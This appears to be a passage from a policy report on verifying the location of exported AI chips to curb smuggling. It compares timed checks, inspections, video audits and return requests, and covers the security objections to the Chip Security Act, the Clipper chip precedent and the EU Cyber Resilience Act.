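A chip that has been responding for months may also stop because it broke or because its owner switched it off or sold it. The unsigned plan would require owners to report such events. Smugglers would file false reports, so it helps to know how many failures are normal. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. If it reported 600 failed chips in its first summer, an inspection would be justified.

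### What the tests show

Researchers have tested delay-based location fairly well on ordinary internet servers. The unsigned plan cites work that located machines to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and work with similar precision in the United States with 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were dense and well placed. Any of these levels of precision would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. But the server operators in such studies are mostly not trying to deceive anyone, and none of these figures comes from tests on AI chips.

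The evidence from AI chips is much thinner. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 but give no accuracy figure. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions H100 demonstrations and says the method can achieve country-level precision, but gives no measurement. The prototype shows that an H100 can take part in a timed check without new hardware, but not how often a chip that is where its owner says it is would fail, or how well the check would withstand an owner determined to beat it.

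In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with the company's servers. An Nvidia official said its accuracy was "on par with what other internet-based services can provide", according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That benchmark is vague because the accuracy of such services ranges from good to poor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate hardware.

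Nvidia has since released a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which appears to be the finished product. Nvidia says it tracks power, temperature and errors, and checks once a day that each GPU's firmware is genuine. The announcement does not mention locating a chip by timing its replies. It describes attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, though the service also monitors Hopper, the family that includes the H100 and H200. Customers choose whether to install it, so for now it could help an honest company find its own servers but would not catch a smuggler.

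Google may have the most practical experience with tracking chips. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security. Google did not comment, and the article gives neither the method nor its accuracy. Google also owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network, so it does not have to locate chips held by someone trying to deceive it.

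The industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company never put anything in writing. Tracking looks feasible on the published evidence, though it is fair to call it untested on chips in smugglers' hands.

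Even a rough result could be useful. Tim Fist, who directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had no idea which chips to investigate once they had gone overseas. A country-level check would at least separate chips that are very likely where they should be from those that need a closer look. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly predicts that location checks will generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

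### Inspections and the dummy servers

The oldest alternative is physical inspection. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first supplies its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of serial numbers and photograph what they find. BIS would often lack a good list to compare against, because its filings show what a company has received over the years, and most companies are not required to keep a log of what is still on site.

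Smugglers can also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege happened in the case they brought in March 2026 against three men linked to Super Micro. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the servers had already gone illegally to China and been replaced with non-working replicas, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and stickers bearing the right serial numbers. During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly pretended to be an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

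If the allegations are true, what the inspectors saw matched their paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against names supplied in advance, making sure the equipment runs, and looking for signs that someone has moved the labels. They also suggest having a running chip prove its identity with its key, which a replica can't do.

A replica could fool the inspector if it contained a cheap computer that forwards the challenge to the real chip in China and returns a genuine signature. The inspector could rule this out by unplugging the server from the network before sending the challenge, or by timing the answer. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to someone in Kuala Lumpur in much under 25 ms, while one in the next rack could reply far sooner.

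Timed checks might have exposed the alleged scheme without a visit. The replicas could not have signed responses, and the real servers in China would have answered too slowly or not at all. Someone would still have had to investigate any missing responses.

A visit also shows only where the chips are that day. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese company DeepSeek used chips that passed inspection in other countries before someone dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, because the "periodic" audits the Act asks for could give a data centre time to prepare. Chips could still leave the day after a random visit, but the owner could never be sure that no further inspection was coming.

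Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If they pick chips at random,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number they check. If a tenth of the chips have gone, checking 22 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If only one in a hundred has gone, the same confidence takes about 230. Smuggling cases usually involve whole shipments, which favours the inspector. In the Malaysian scheme that CNAS described, all 2,400 chips left, so a single honest check afterwards would have been enough. The sample has to cover each buyer separately, though, because a few hundred chips taken at random from all the world's exports could easily miss a small buyer whose chips had all vanished.

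### Documents, cameras and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compare inspections and timed checks with several other methods that could be ready in about a year. The effectiveness ratings in the table are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers; many small resellers |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive; staged equipment; chips can leave afterwards |
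| Fixed cameras | Medium | Fake or staged video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Fake or staged video; labels can mislead |
| Random return request | High | A smuggler might bring the chip back in time |
| Timed replies | High | Copied keys; chips that are offline |

Tracing documents means following a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. The chips are often easy to trace at first, because only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's products, but they become harder to trace once those distributors sell to small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks are best for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers. The checks would do little to stop a smuggler who can obtain convincing forgeries.

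Remote video avoids the travel. In one version, fixed cameras watch the racks, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. Each camera signs its footage with its own key and stays in view of another camera, so anyone tampering with one appears on the other. In the other version, an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. AI that can generate convincing live video threatens both versions. Even genuine footage would not have exposed the dummy servers if it showed only their labels, so the auditor should also have the chips sign something.

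Another limit is that monitoring declared sites can miss what happens elsewhere. The IAEA's early system concentrated on inspecting facilities that countries had declared, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, cameras in a Malaysian data centre can show that chips are missing, but not which building in China they went to.

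Under a random return request, BIS would choose a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm the chip's identity and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, since data centres already replace faulty GPUs, and that BIS could lend the owner a spare while the chip is away. These offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

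They also argue that the short deadline helps to show that the chip was already in the country. This seems optimistic, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours and a smuggler who found the right chip quickly might get it back within two days. The method's main value is probably that doing this repeatedly for randomly chosen chips would be expensive and risky. Having a courier collect the chip from the data centre within a few hours would give the smuggler much less time.

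CSET is less enthusiastic about return requests, which it calls mail-in inspections. It judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and considers both mail-in and video inspections less robust than timed checks. It prefers to combine a central timing system with physical inspections to follow up leads. Avellar and Grunewald would also start with timed checks, but use video for regular confirmation and reserve most visits for risky exports and suspicious results.

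### Which check to use when

So many chips are smuggled that some automatic first check is hard to avoid. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. To find them, inspectors would have to search through the much larger number of chips that went where they should. A companion analysis from CSET finds timed checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommends adding a few visits.

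A workable scheme would apply a different check at each stage of a chip's life:

| Situation | Routine check | Reason to investigate further |
|---|---|---|
| Before export | Documents, buyer's identity, and a record of each chip's serial number and public key | Hidden ownership or inconsistent papers |
| In transit or storage | Deadline for the first signed reply; trackers on risky shipments | The deadline passes or the shipment changes course |
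| Running and online | Timed replies, for example weekly | Repeated slow replies, or silence |
| Online near a restricted country | Timed replies from closer landmarks, with some inspections | No reply fast enough to rule out the other side of the border |
| Deliberately offline | Short-notice inspections in which chips sign a challenge | Missing chips or refused access |
| Reported broken or switched off | Inspection or return request for a random sample | Far more failures than normal |

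For sites near a border, the unsigned plan also suggests using satellite signals that carry a digital signature, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. These signals are harder to fake than ordinary GPS, but the chip's owner would have to install an antenna and cooperate with the check.

CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes owners. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If the responsibility passed to each new owner, a smuggler could buy chips through a shell company and then be the one reporting where they are.

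The weekly timed check should be available only for chips that can protect their keys. Nvidia's older A100 has no hardware for proving its identity to an outsider, so its owners would have to rely on inspections and return requests. An H100 could take part, but its replies should count for less if the owner is a new reseller in a high-risk country than if the owner is an established cloud company that also accepts visits. Inspecting the reseller a few times a year would help check whether the chips' keys are secure, as well as where the chips are. If a chip has been replying from Kuala Lumpur every week and the inspector finds an empty rack, somebody has copied its key or found a way to forward its replies.

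## Keeping location checks from weakening the chip

A location check adds a function that the chip's owner did not ask for and may not be able to remove. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, argues that the Chip Security Act could make chips less secure by adding such a function. Nvidia criticizes built-in controls more generally in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which supports the Act, makes the main reply in *Separating Fact From Fiction*.

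Critics often discuss location checks, workload monitoring and kill switches together, which makes the dispute confusing. A location check only requires a chip to sign a number, while workload monitoring reports what the chip is computing. An intruder would gain much more by taking over a kill switch than a location check.

### Another program on the network

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use a location mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. Any program that accepts messages from outside has to interpret them, and a mistake in that code may let an attacker take control by sending a malformed message. A mandate would make this more dangerous because a great many chips would run similar code, their owners could not remove it, and attackers would know it was there. An intelligence service could justify spending heavily to find a single flaw that worked on all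 of them.

CAIS replies that recent GPUs already answer remote attestation requests, so a location check would extend an existing system and introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". The hardware claim is true, because attestation already provides most of what a location check needs, but the worry is mainly about software. New software for communicating with landmark servers will have bugs, as Nvidia's existing software does.

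The same objection applies to remote management, automatic updates and any other networked firmware. Data centres accept those risks because they find the functions useful, and Nvidia now wants some customers to accept location software too. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the service verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses communication delays and other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be.

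Nvidia's 2025 statement defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as different from hardware backdoors. The software will no longer be optional for these neoclouds. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but that a government mandate would make American AI look state-controlled. The article may be right about customers' trust, but a bug is equally dangerous whether a company or a government required the code.

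A legal mandate adds one security problem, because a company that finds a flaw in the required software might have to choose between running flawed code and breaking the law. If the software were voluntary, the company could turn it off immediately.

Old chips make this worse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that they could keep vulnerabilities that newer models no longer have, which would burden security teams that already struggle with products nearing end of life. All firmware has this problem, but a mandate could keep an unpatched network function running on a chip that its owner would otherwise disconnect. CAIS does not address this objection, and the June text of the Act has no rule for when a chip's location checks may end.

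### A register worth stealing

Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an adversary who found a flaw in the location checks might learn where chips are in sensitive government, military and infrastructure systems. Commerce would not have to apply the Act to chips inside the United States, but that protects American sites only if manufacturers leave the location function out of chips sold there or ship it switched off.

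The register that the June text lets Commerce keep would be a more valuable target than any single chip. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could learn which allied ministries have AI chips, how many, and in which buildings. Large commercial data centres are hard to hide, so their addresses matter less, but a defence laboratory may have good reason to hide a small cluster. Smugglers could also use the register to see which identities to copy.

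Supporters have a fairly good answer for the timed check itself. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". CAIS adds that operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. Knowing that the chip is somewhere within 50 miles is much less intrusive than collecting that data.

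But CAIS also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem to report. The June text does not guarantee that. If Commerce kept a register, it could demand the data from companies even without evidence of diversion. Imprecise location checks would do little to protect privacy if the register listed each chip's street address.

### From finding chips to switching them off

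The most alarming objections concern kill switches. An attacker who stole the key to a kill switch could shut down the chips without finding a bug, because they are designed to shut down when the key is used. Nvidia calls such controls single points of failure and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a shutdown could put lives at risk if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure systems that lacked adequate backup.

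These are good reasons not to build a kill switch. Many of Nvidia's examples of GPU uses, such as CT scanners and games consoles, would fall outside the Act, but a hospital can also depend on software running in a data centre. These reasons don't apply to a function that can only sign a number, because the chip would carry on computing even if it failed every location check.

The June text of the Chip Security Act does not mandate a kill switch for chips, although O'Grady (2026) says in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that the Act does. O'Grady, who also wrote the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's critique, had a better case against the Senate's 2025 bill, which required the government to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The June text drops that phrase but still calls for a study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use",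 which could include disabling a chip. Commerce would not have to adopt any of them. The June text does not forbid kill switches either, so CAIS overstates the protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" them.

Location checks could lead to pressure for stronger controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites a 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND for chips that do only a limited amount of processing before the owner must renew a licence. Another RAND proposal would limit which chips a chip could communicate with. The Center also notes that a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is used, since a server in Singapore might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. If every chip passed its location check while banned customers used some of them over the internet, officials would have a reason to ask for workload monitoring next.

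A location check gives the manufacturer little new technical power. Nvidia signs the firmware its GPUs accept, so it could already write an update that disables them. Today an owner who distrusts an update can refuse it. Under the sample baseline, refusing would be harder because a chip with outdated firmware would eventually fail its location check. This is the most plausible way a location rule could make a kill switch easier to introduce.

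### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Critics of the Act often cite the Clipper chip, the National Security Agency's 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. The factory gave each chip a unique key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. The chip encrypted the call's key with its unique key, then encrypted the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips.

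Officials with legal authority would remove the outer layer, read the serial number, collect the two halves of that chip's key and decrypt the call. To stop users from evading this, the receiving chip was designed to work only if the checksum was correct.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying random blocks until one passed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that this took about 40 minutes on average with prototype hardware. The call was still strongly encrypted, but the block meant for the government contained nonsense.

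The flaw Blaze found let users keep the government out, but it did not let anyone listen to other people's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is therefore wrong to say it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", a claim O'Grady repeats in 2026. Exploiting the flaw is more like faking a location check, because Blaze's caller, like a smuggler with a copied key, satisfied the mechanism while giving officials nothing useful.

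Anyone who obtained both agencies' key collections and the common key could also have read Clipper calls on a huge scale without authorisation. Location checks need no such collection, because each private key stays inside its chip and the verifier holds only public keys. The nearest equivalent is the location register, which could expose where chips are but not what they are computing.

Clipper failed commercially too. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone included it, and it lost its political support. The standard was voluntary, so manufacturers could sell phones without it. American chip exporters would not have that choice under the Act, although their foreign customers might buy from someone else.

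CAIS rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip because location checks need no new hardware, cannot read customers' data and would operate openly under companies' control. It is right that no new hardware is needed for chips that already have a protected key. Whether the software could reach customers' data depends on how well the manufacturer isolates it. The government kept Clipper's encryption algorithm secret, and the June text does not require anyone to publish the code for location checks, so their openness depends on decisions that Commerce has yet to make.

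O'Grady also concedes that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a system. A properly designed location check should threaten neither, although a bug in the check could threaten both.

### China's accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The accusation came weeks after the US government reversed its restriction on selling the chip to China.

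The regulator offered very little evidence. Its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), says that "serious security issues" had come to light. It mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and says that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". Even if they were, that would not show that the H20 contains them, and the notice describes no test of an H20 and identifies no suspicious code.

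Some news reports made the accusation sound more definite. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) said the regulator had asserted that the H20's built-in tracking and shutdown technologies gave it a backdoor vulnerability. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, was more careful. He discussed the consequences "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

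Nvidia denied the accusation the same day and said its chips gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in the August statement, as Gülen (2025) reports in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip "back doors" for China*. Outsiders would struggle to prove either side right. Undocumented registers, such as those Gu and colleagues found in the H100, are common in complex chips. They are not evidence of a backdoor, but they make a denial hard to check.

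The direct legal threat was small. Geopolitechs says that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law and that the maximum fine for a company would likely be 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. China opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Micron failed the review on 21 May, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products.

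Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. By January 2026, China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited in a Washington Examiner photo caption. It would be odd for officials to allow this if they had found proof of a remote kill switch in the H20, which belongs to the same family of Nvidia chips. However, the approval does not show that the regulator had found the H20 safe, since it concerned a different chip and China also needed computing power.

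The H20 case suggests that even a proposed location check can give a foreign government grounds for suspicion. It is weak evidence that location checks create backdoors, because no US law required such a check in the H20. A good design can let customers inspect the check, though it can't prevent accusations.

### Rules for a safe location check

A standard could address most of the technical objections by limiting what the location function can do. The table gives one possible set of rules.

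| Rule | Objection it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The server opens every connection, and the chip sends only signed replies | Intruders gain a new way in | Bugs in the code that reads a landmark's messages |
| The function accepts no commands | Somebody could use it as a kill switch | A later firmware update could add one |
| Replies contain minimal data | The check could spy on customers | Landmarks learn when a chip is online |
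| Location checks have their own key | One stolen key exposes everything | Theft of the chip's main secret |
| Results are precise only to country level | Thieves could learn where chips are | Export documents still contain addresses |
| Different systems hold different parts of the register | One database becomes a valuable target | Dishonest insiders; slower investigations |
| The code is open to outside review | The manufacturer could hide a backdoor | Functions hidden in the silicon |
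| Owners can switch off a flawed check, and it expires when support ends | Flaws persist, especially in old chips | A period without timed replies |

#### Connections and commands

The phrase "outbound only" needs some care, because the landmark still has to send the chip a random number. The server can start the conversation, though. It opens an encrypted connection to an approved landmark, and the landmark and the chip use that connection to agree on the temporary secret behind the timed reply:

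reply = HMAC(temporary secret, random number)

The data centre's firewall can block every incoming connection and allow outgoing ones only to a short list of landmarks. The chip should accept only two kinds of input, both of fixed length, and discard anything else: the random number and the landmark's half of the exchange that creates the secret. Code this simple is much easier to test than a general remote-management system, though it could still contain a mistake.

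The location function should have no way to change clock speeds, read customers' memory or install firmware. A testing laboratory could check this by sending malformed messages and confirming that the chip sends either a valid reply or no reply. An intruder who controlled the landmark server could lie about the chip's location but could not use the location function to shut the chip down.

Manufacturers should not be able to bundle a new location function with an urgent security fix, because owners would have to accept both to get the fix. A standard could require separate version numbers and public notice of any change to what the location function can do. This would make it hard to introduce a kill switch quietly, though a government could still order one by law.

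#### Data and keys

A chip's reply to a location check needs to show which chip sent it, which firmware the chip runs and that the reply is fresh. It does not need to include the chip's temperature, workload or customer. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a location check, the standard should exclude the service's maintenance data from what Nvidia sends the government.

The key for location checks should also be separate from the keys that protect customers' data. Caliptra's method for deriving secrets can be adapted for this:

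location secret = HMAC(current secret, "location")

The chip derives unrelated secrets from a single root secret by using a different label for each, such as "customer data". Someone who stole the location secret could fake the chip's location but could not decrypt a customer's model with it. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware should be on a separate system from any key the landmarks use, so that an intruder at a landmark can't sign an update. These protections fail if an attacker extracts the root secret. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the chip itself, where removing it would take highly specialised tools.

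#### Precision and the register

CAIS puts the precision of a timed check at about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Export control rarely requires either level of precision. IAPS distinguishes between verifying that a chip is in a particular place and verifying that it is not in a restricted one. The second is usually enough for export control and reveals less about where the chip is.

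A landmark could therefore round every reply time up to the next whole millisecond before saving it. A time of 2.3 ms would become 3 ms, which places the chip within 300 km of the landmark. Rounding up enlarges the circle where the chip could be, so it can't wrongly clear a chip in China. More chips near borders would fail the check, so landmarks there could use the exact time to decide whether a chip passed and then delete that time. For most chips, the permanent record could consist of a date, a country and whether the chip passed.

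Protecting the register takes more than rounding, because BIS will sometimes need a name and address. Clipper's designers divided sensitive information between two organisations, an idea worth borrowing here. One system could hold each chip's public key, permitted country and test results under a code number. Another could link the code to the owner and building. An investigator with a failed check or a seized server would request only the relevant record, and both systems would log the request. An intruder would have to break into both systems to match all the chips' details to their owners and buildings.

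Leaving names and addresses with exporters would be simpler, but some exporters may be smugglers themselves. The single responsible body that CSET recommends could run the scheme if different staff controlled the two systems. It should delete addresses once they are no longer useful for investigations. Under the June text, Commerce would seek comments on how companies should share information securely, so it could settle these details in the regulations. The text already protects much of what companies submit from public disclosure, but not from hacking.

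#### Review and switching off

Manufacturers should publish the source code of the location function and a way to build it. Anyone could then build the firmware and check that its hash matches the one in the chip's attestation. Smugglers could also read the code, but the location check should be secure as long as the keys are secret. Nvidia would not have to publish the rest of its firmware, although reviewers would need access to the parts that keep the location function separate from the rest.

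CSIS wants NIST to lead an independent feasibility review before the government mandates controls on chips. That is sensible, particularly if NIST invites researchers to attack real hardware. Blaze found Clipper's flaw by testing a prototype before the design had spread widely. But a software review can't rule out a function hidden in the silicon, and the Chinese regulator might not trust an American agency's findings. Allied governments could reduce that distrust by choosing their own laboratories for the review.

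The owner should be able to turn off the location function when the manufacturer or a recognised security agency confirms a serious flaw. The switch should be local, because a remote one would add another command channel. Smugglers would want to use this exception, so turning the function off should set a deadline for another form of verification. For example, the owner could have 30 days to install a fix or arrange an inspection, with less time for a new reseller in a high-risk country. Commerce could set these deadlines under the Act's allowance for reasonable repair time.

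The same arrangement would work for old chips. When the manufacturer stops issuing security fixes, the owner could disable the location function and switch to inspections or return requests. BIS would have more old machines to visit, but it would no longer require owners to keep unmaintained software online.

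## Writing the standard into law and testing chips against it

To turn a list of controls into law, legislators must decide which ones to put in the statute, who writes the details, which chips must comply and who checks them. They have made these decisions for other products, with mixed results.

### What Congress writes and what it delegates

Congress could list the controls in the statute itself. Manufacturers would then know their duties immediately, and a later Commerce Department could not quietly weaken the standard. But only Congress could correct a mistake, which might take years.

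The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never became law, set some details itself and left others to regulators. It defined covered chips and computers by naming four export control classes. Two of them, 3A090 and 4A090, are the main AI classes, but a third, 3A001, covers many electronic components unrelated to AI. The list also left out the ".z" classes, so it might have missed an AI server with strong encryption. For checks on foreign buyers, the bill gave a new Commerce office a year to write the rules and listed what they had to include "at a minimum", such as the customer's name, the place of use and the real owners.

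A minimum list of that kind would suit chip security. Congress would name the properties a chip must have, and an agency would write the tests and update them. Delegating everything to the agency would risk a late or empty standard. That risk is real under the June text of the Chip Security Act because it gives Commerce so much discretion.

The next decision is whether to require results or particular technologies. A requirement to include a named technology, such as Caliptra, is easy to check. But the technology may become outdated, and a chip can contain a protection that its manufacturer has switched off. Rules about results are harder to check. California's 2018 law on connected devices requires "reasonable" security features and counts a unique password for each device as one, which tempts manufacturers to do nothing more.

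A draft from CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, combines the two approaches. Each technical requirement in *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) states a result, lists approved ways to achieve it, and explains when the requirement applies and how to assess it. An American standard could copy that layout, provided laboratories could also accept new methods that work equally well.

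### Who should write the tests

BIS knows how smugglers operate and can enforce a rule, but it is not a hardware laboratory. NIST has long written cryptographic standards but does not enforce export controls. Industry bodies such as the Trusted Computing Group know the hardware best, but their members have an interest in a standard that their current products already meet.

CNAS recommends that NIST develop the standards with industry and with international bodies such as the IEEE and ISO, building on existing specifications. CSIS wants a NIST-led review of standards and feasibility before any mandate. It argues that NIST could work with allies to avoid conflicting national rules and separate credible technology from "unproven startup claims". The second point is somewhat persuasive, because some of those promoting location checks are companies that sell location technology.

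CSIS, responding to the original bill's 180-day deadline, notes that major chip design changes typically take two to three years. This is a good reason to let NIST finish its work before Commerce requires new hardware, but a weaker reason to delay the firmware requirements in Level 1 of the sample baseline, which Hopper and Blackwell chips could probably meet within months. A review with no end date would also give opponents an easy way to postpone the standard indefinitely.

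BIS and NIST could divide the work. BIS would describe the attackers and set how expensive an attack must be, NIST would write the tests, and both would reuse industry protocols such as SPDM. Commerce could apply Level 1 while NIST reviewed the rest.

### Which sales and which chips

A standard for exports alone would be the easiest to pass, because BIS already has the powers and penalties it needs. However, a smuggler could buy unprotected servers in California and secretly ship them abroad. Many of the most valuable AI models also run in American data centres, which would have weaker legal protection than foreign ones.

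Applying the standard to domestic sales would close both gaps, but export law does not cover a sale between two companies in Texas. Congress would have to give Commerce separate authority, and manufacturers could probably challenge the resulting rules in court more easily than export rules. The extra hardware cost should be small because manufacturers generally sell the same silicon everywhere. The sensible approach is to require the security properties for every sale and location checks only for exports.

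Chips already sold need different treatment. Nobody can add fuses to an H100 that is already installed, so applying the full standard to old chips would only stop honest owners from reselling them. Manufacturers can still offer firmware updates for those chips and report flaws in them, which is roughly how the European Union deals with older products.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest existing law to a minimum standard for AI chips. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include nearly all hardware and software that can connect directly or indirectly to a device or network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give integrated circuits as an example, so the law covers an AI chip sold in Europe wherever its manufacturer is based. The law concerns products made available on the market, so it probably doesn't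 cover a chip that a company makes only for its own data centres.

#### Which class AI chips belong to

The Act has a default category and stricter ones for "important" products (Class I and Class II) and "critical" products. The category affects who checks the product more than what the product must do. Manufacturers can assess default products themselves, and Class I products too if they follow a recognised European standard or hold a suitable certificate. An outside body must take part in assessing all other Class I products and all Class II products.

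The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these categories but does not mention GPUs or AI accelerators. Two Class I descriptions come close. One covers microprocessors that carry out "central processing functions" and have security features meant to protect something beyond the chip. A GPU has such features, but it works alongside a central processor rather than replacing it. The other covers chips custom-designed for a specific function or application, with the same kind of security features. Google's TPU fits that description fairly well, and better than Nvidia's GPUs, which run many kinds of program.

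AMD expects its "processors and FPGAs with security-features" to be in Class I, but does not say whether that includes its Instinct AI chips. Class I therefore looks likely, but not certain, for AI chips with a root of trust. The Commission could settle this by changing the lists of important and critical products, which the law firm CMS notes it can do by delegated act.

A server may be in a lower category than the chip inside it, because the category depends on the core function of the whole product. Including a Class I component does not move the product into Class I. Servers are not on the list, so an eight-GPU server would probably be a default product that its manufacturer could assess alone. Software that runs containers is in Class II. An American drafter who wanted to cover management controllers should name the server.

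#### What the Act requires

The essential requirements mostly specify the results a product must achieve. The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* first require "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and ban the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Other requirements include secure default settings, security updates, protection against unauthorised access, encryption where appropriate, and a limit on the data a product processes. Manufacturers must also keep a list of software components, fix flaws promptly and run a process for receiving reports of new ones.

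CENELEC's 95-page draft turns these into tests for Class I processors. Its headings cover much of the sample baseline, including chip identity and authentication, secure start-up and updates, isolation, storage and cryptography. If the Commission formally cites the finished standard, chips that meet it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

The Act also gives duties to importers, which would help with a question the June text of the Chip Security Act leaves open. Under the European Union's published text, an importer must check that the manufacturer has assessed the product and prepared the technical documents, and must not sell a product it has reason to think does not comply. In an American version, the chip designer could be responsible for the security properties, and each server maker or exporter could be responsible for confirming that the chip was on an approved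 list.

#### The dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 30 October 2026 | The Commission's deadline for the microprocessor standard |
| 10 February 2027 | Listed publication date for that standard |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply |

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms the dates for reporting and for most other duties. The European Commission set the October deadline in its request to the standards bodies. If CENELEC publishes on the listed date, it will be more than three months late, 26 months after the Cyber Resilience Act took effect. Commerce would have 12 months under the Chip Security Act, with no equivalent draft to start from.

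Manufacturers have had three years to prepare, which is about the time CSIS gives for a major design change. From December 2027 the duties apply to every unit that goes on the market, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by continuing to make an older design. Units already on the market by then are exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty does cover them (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

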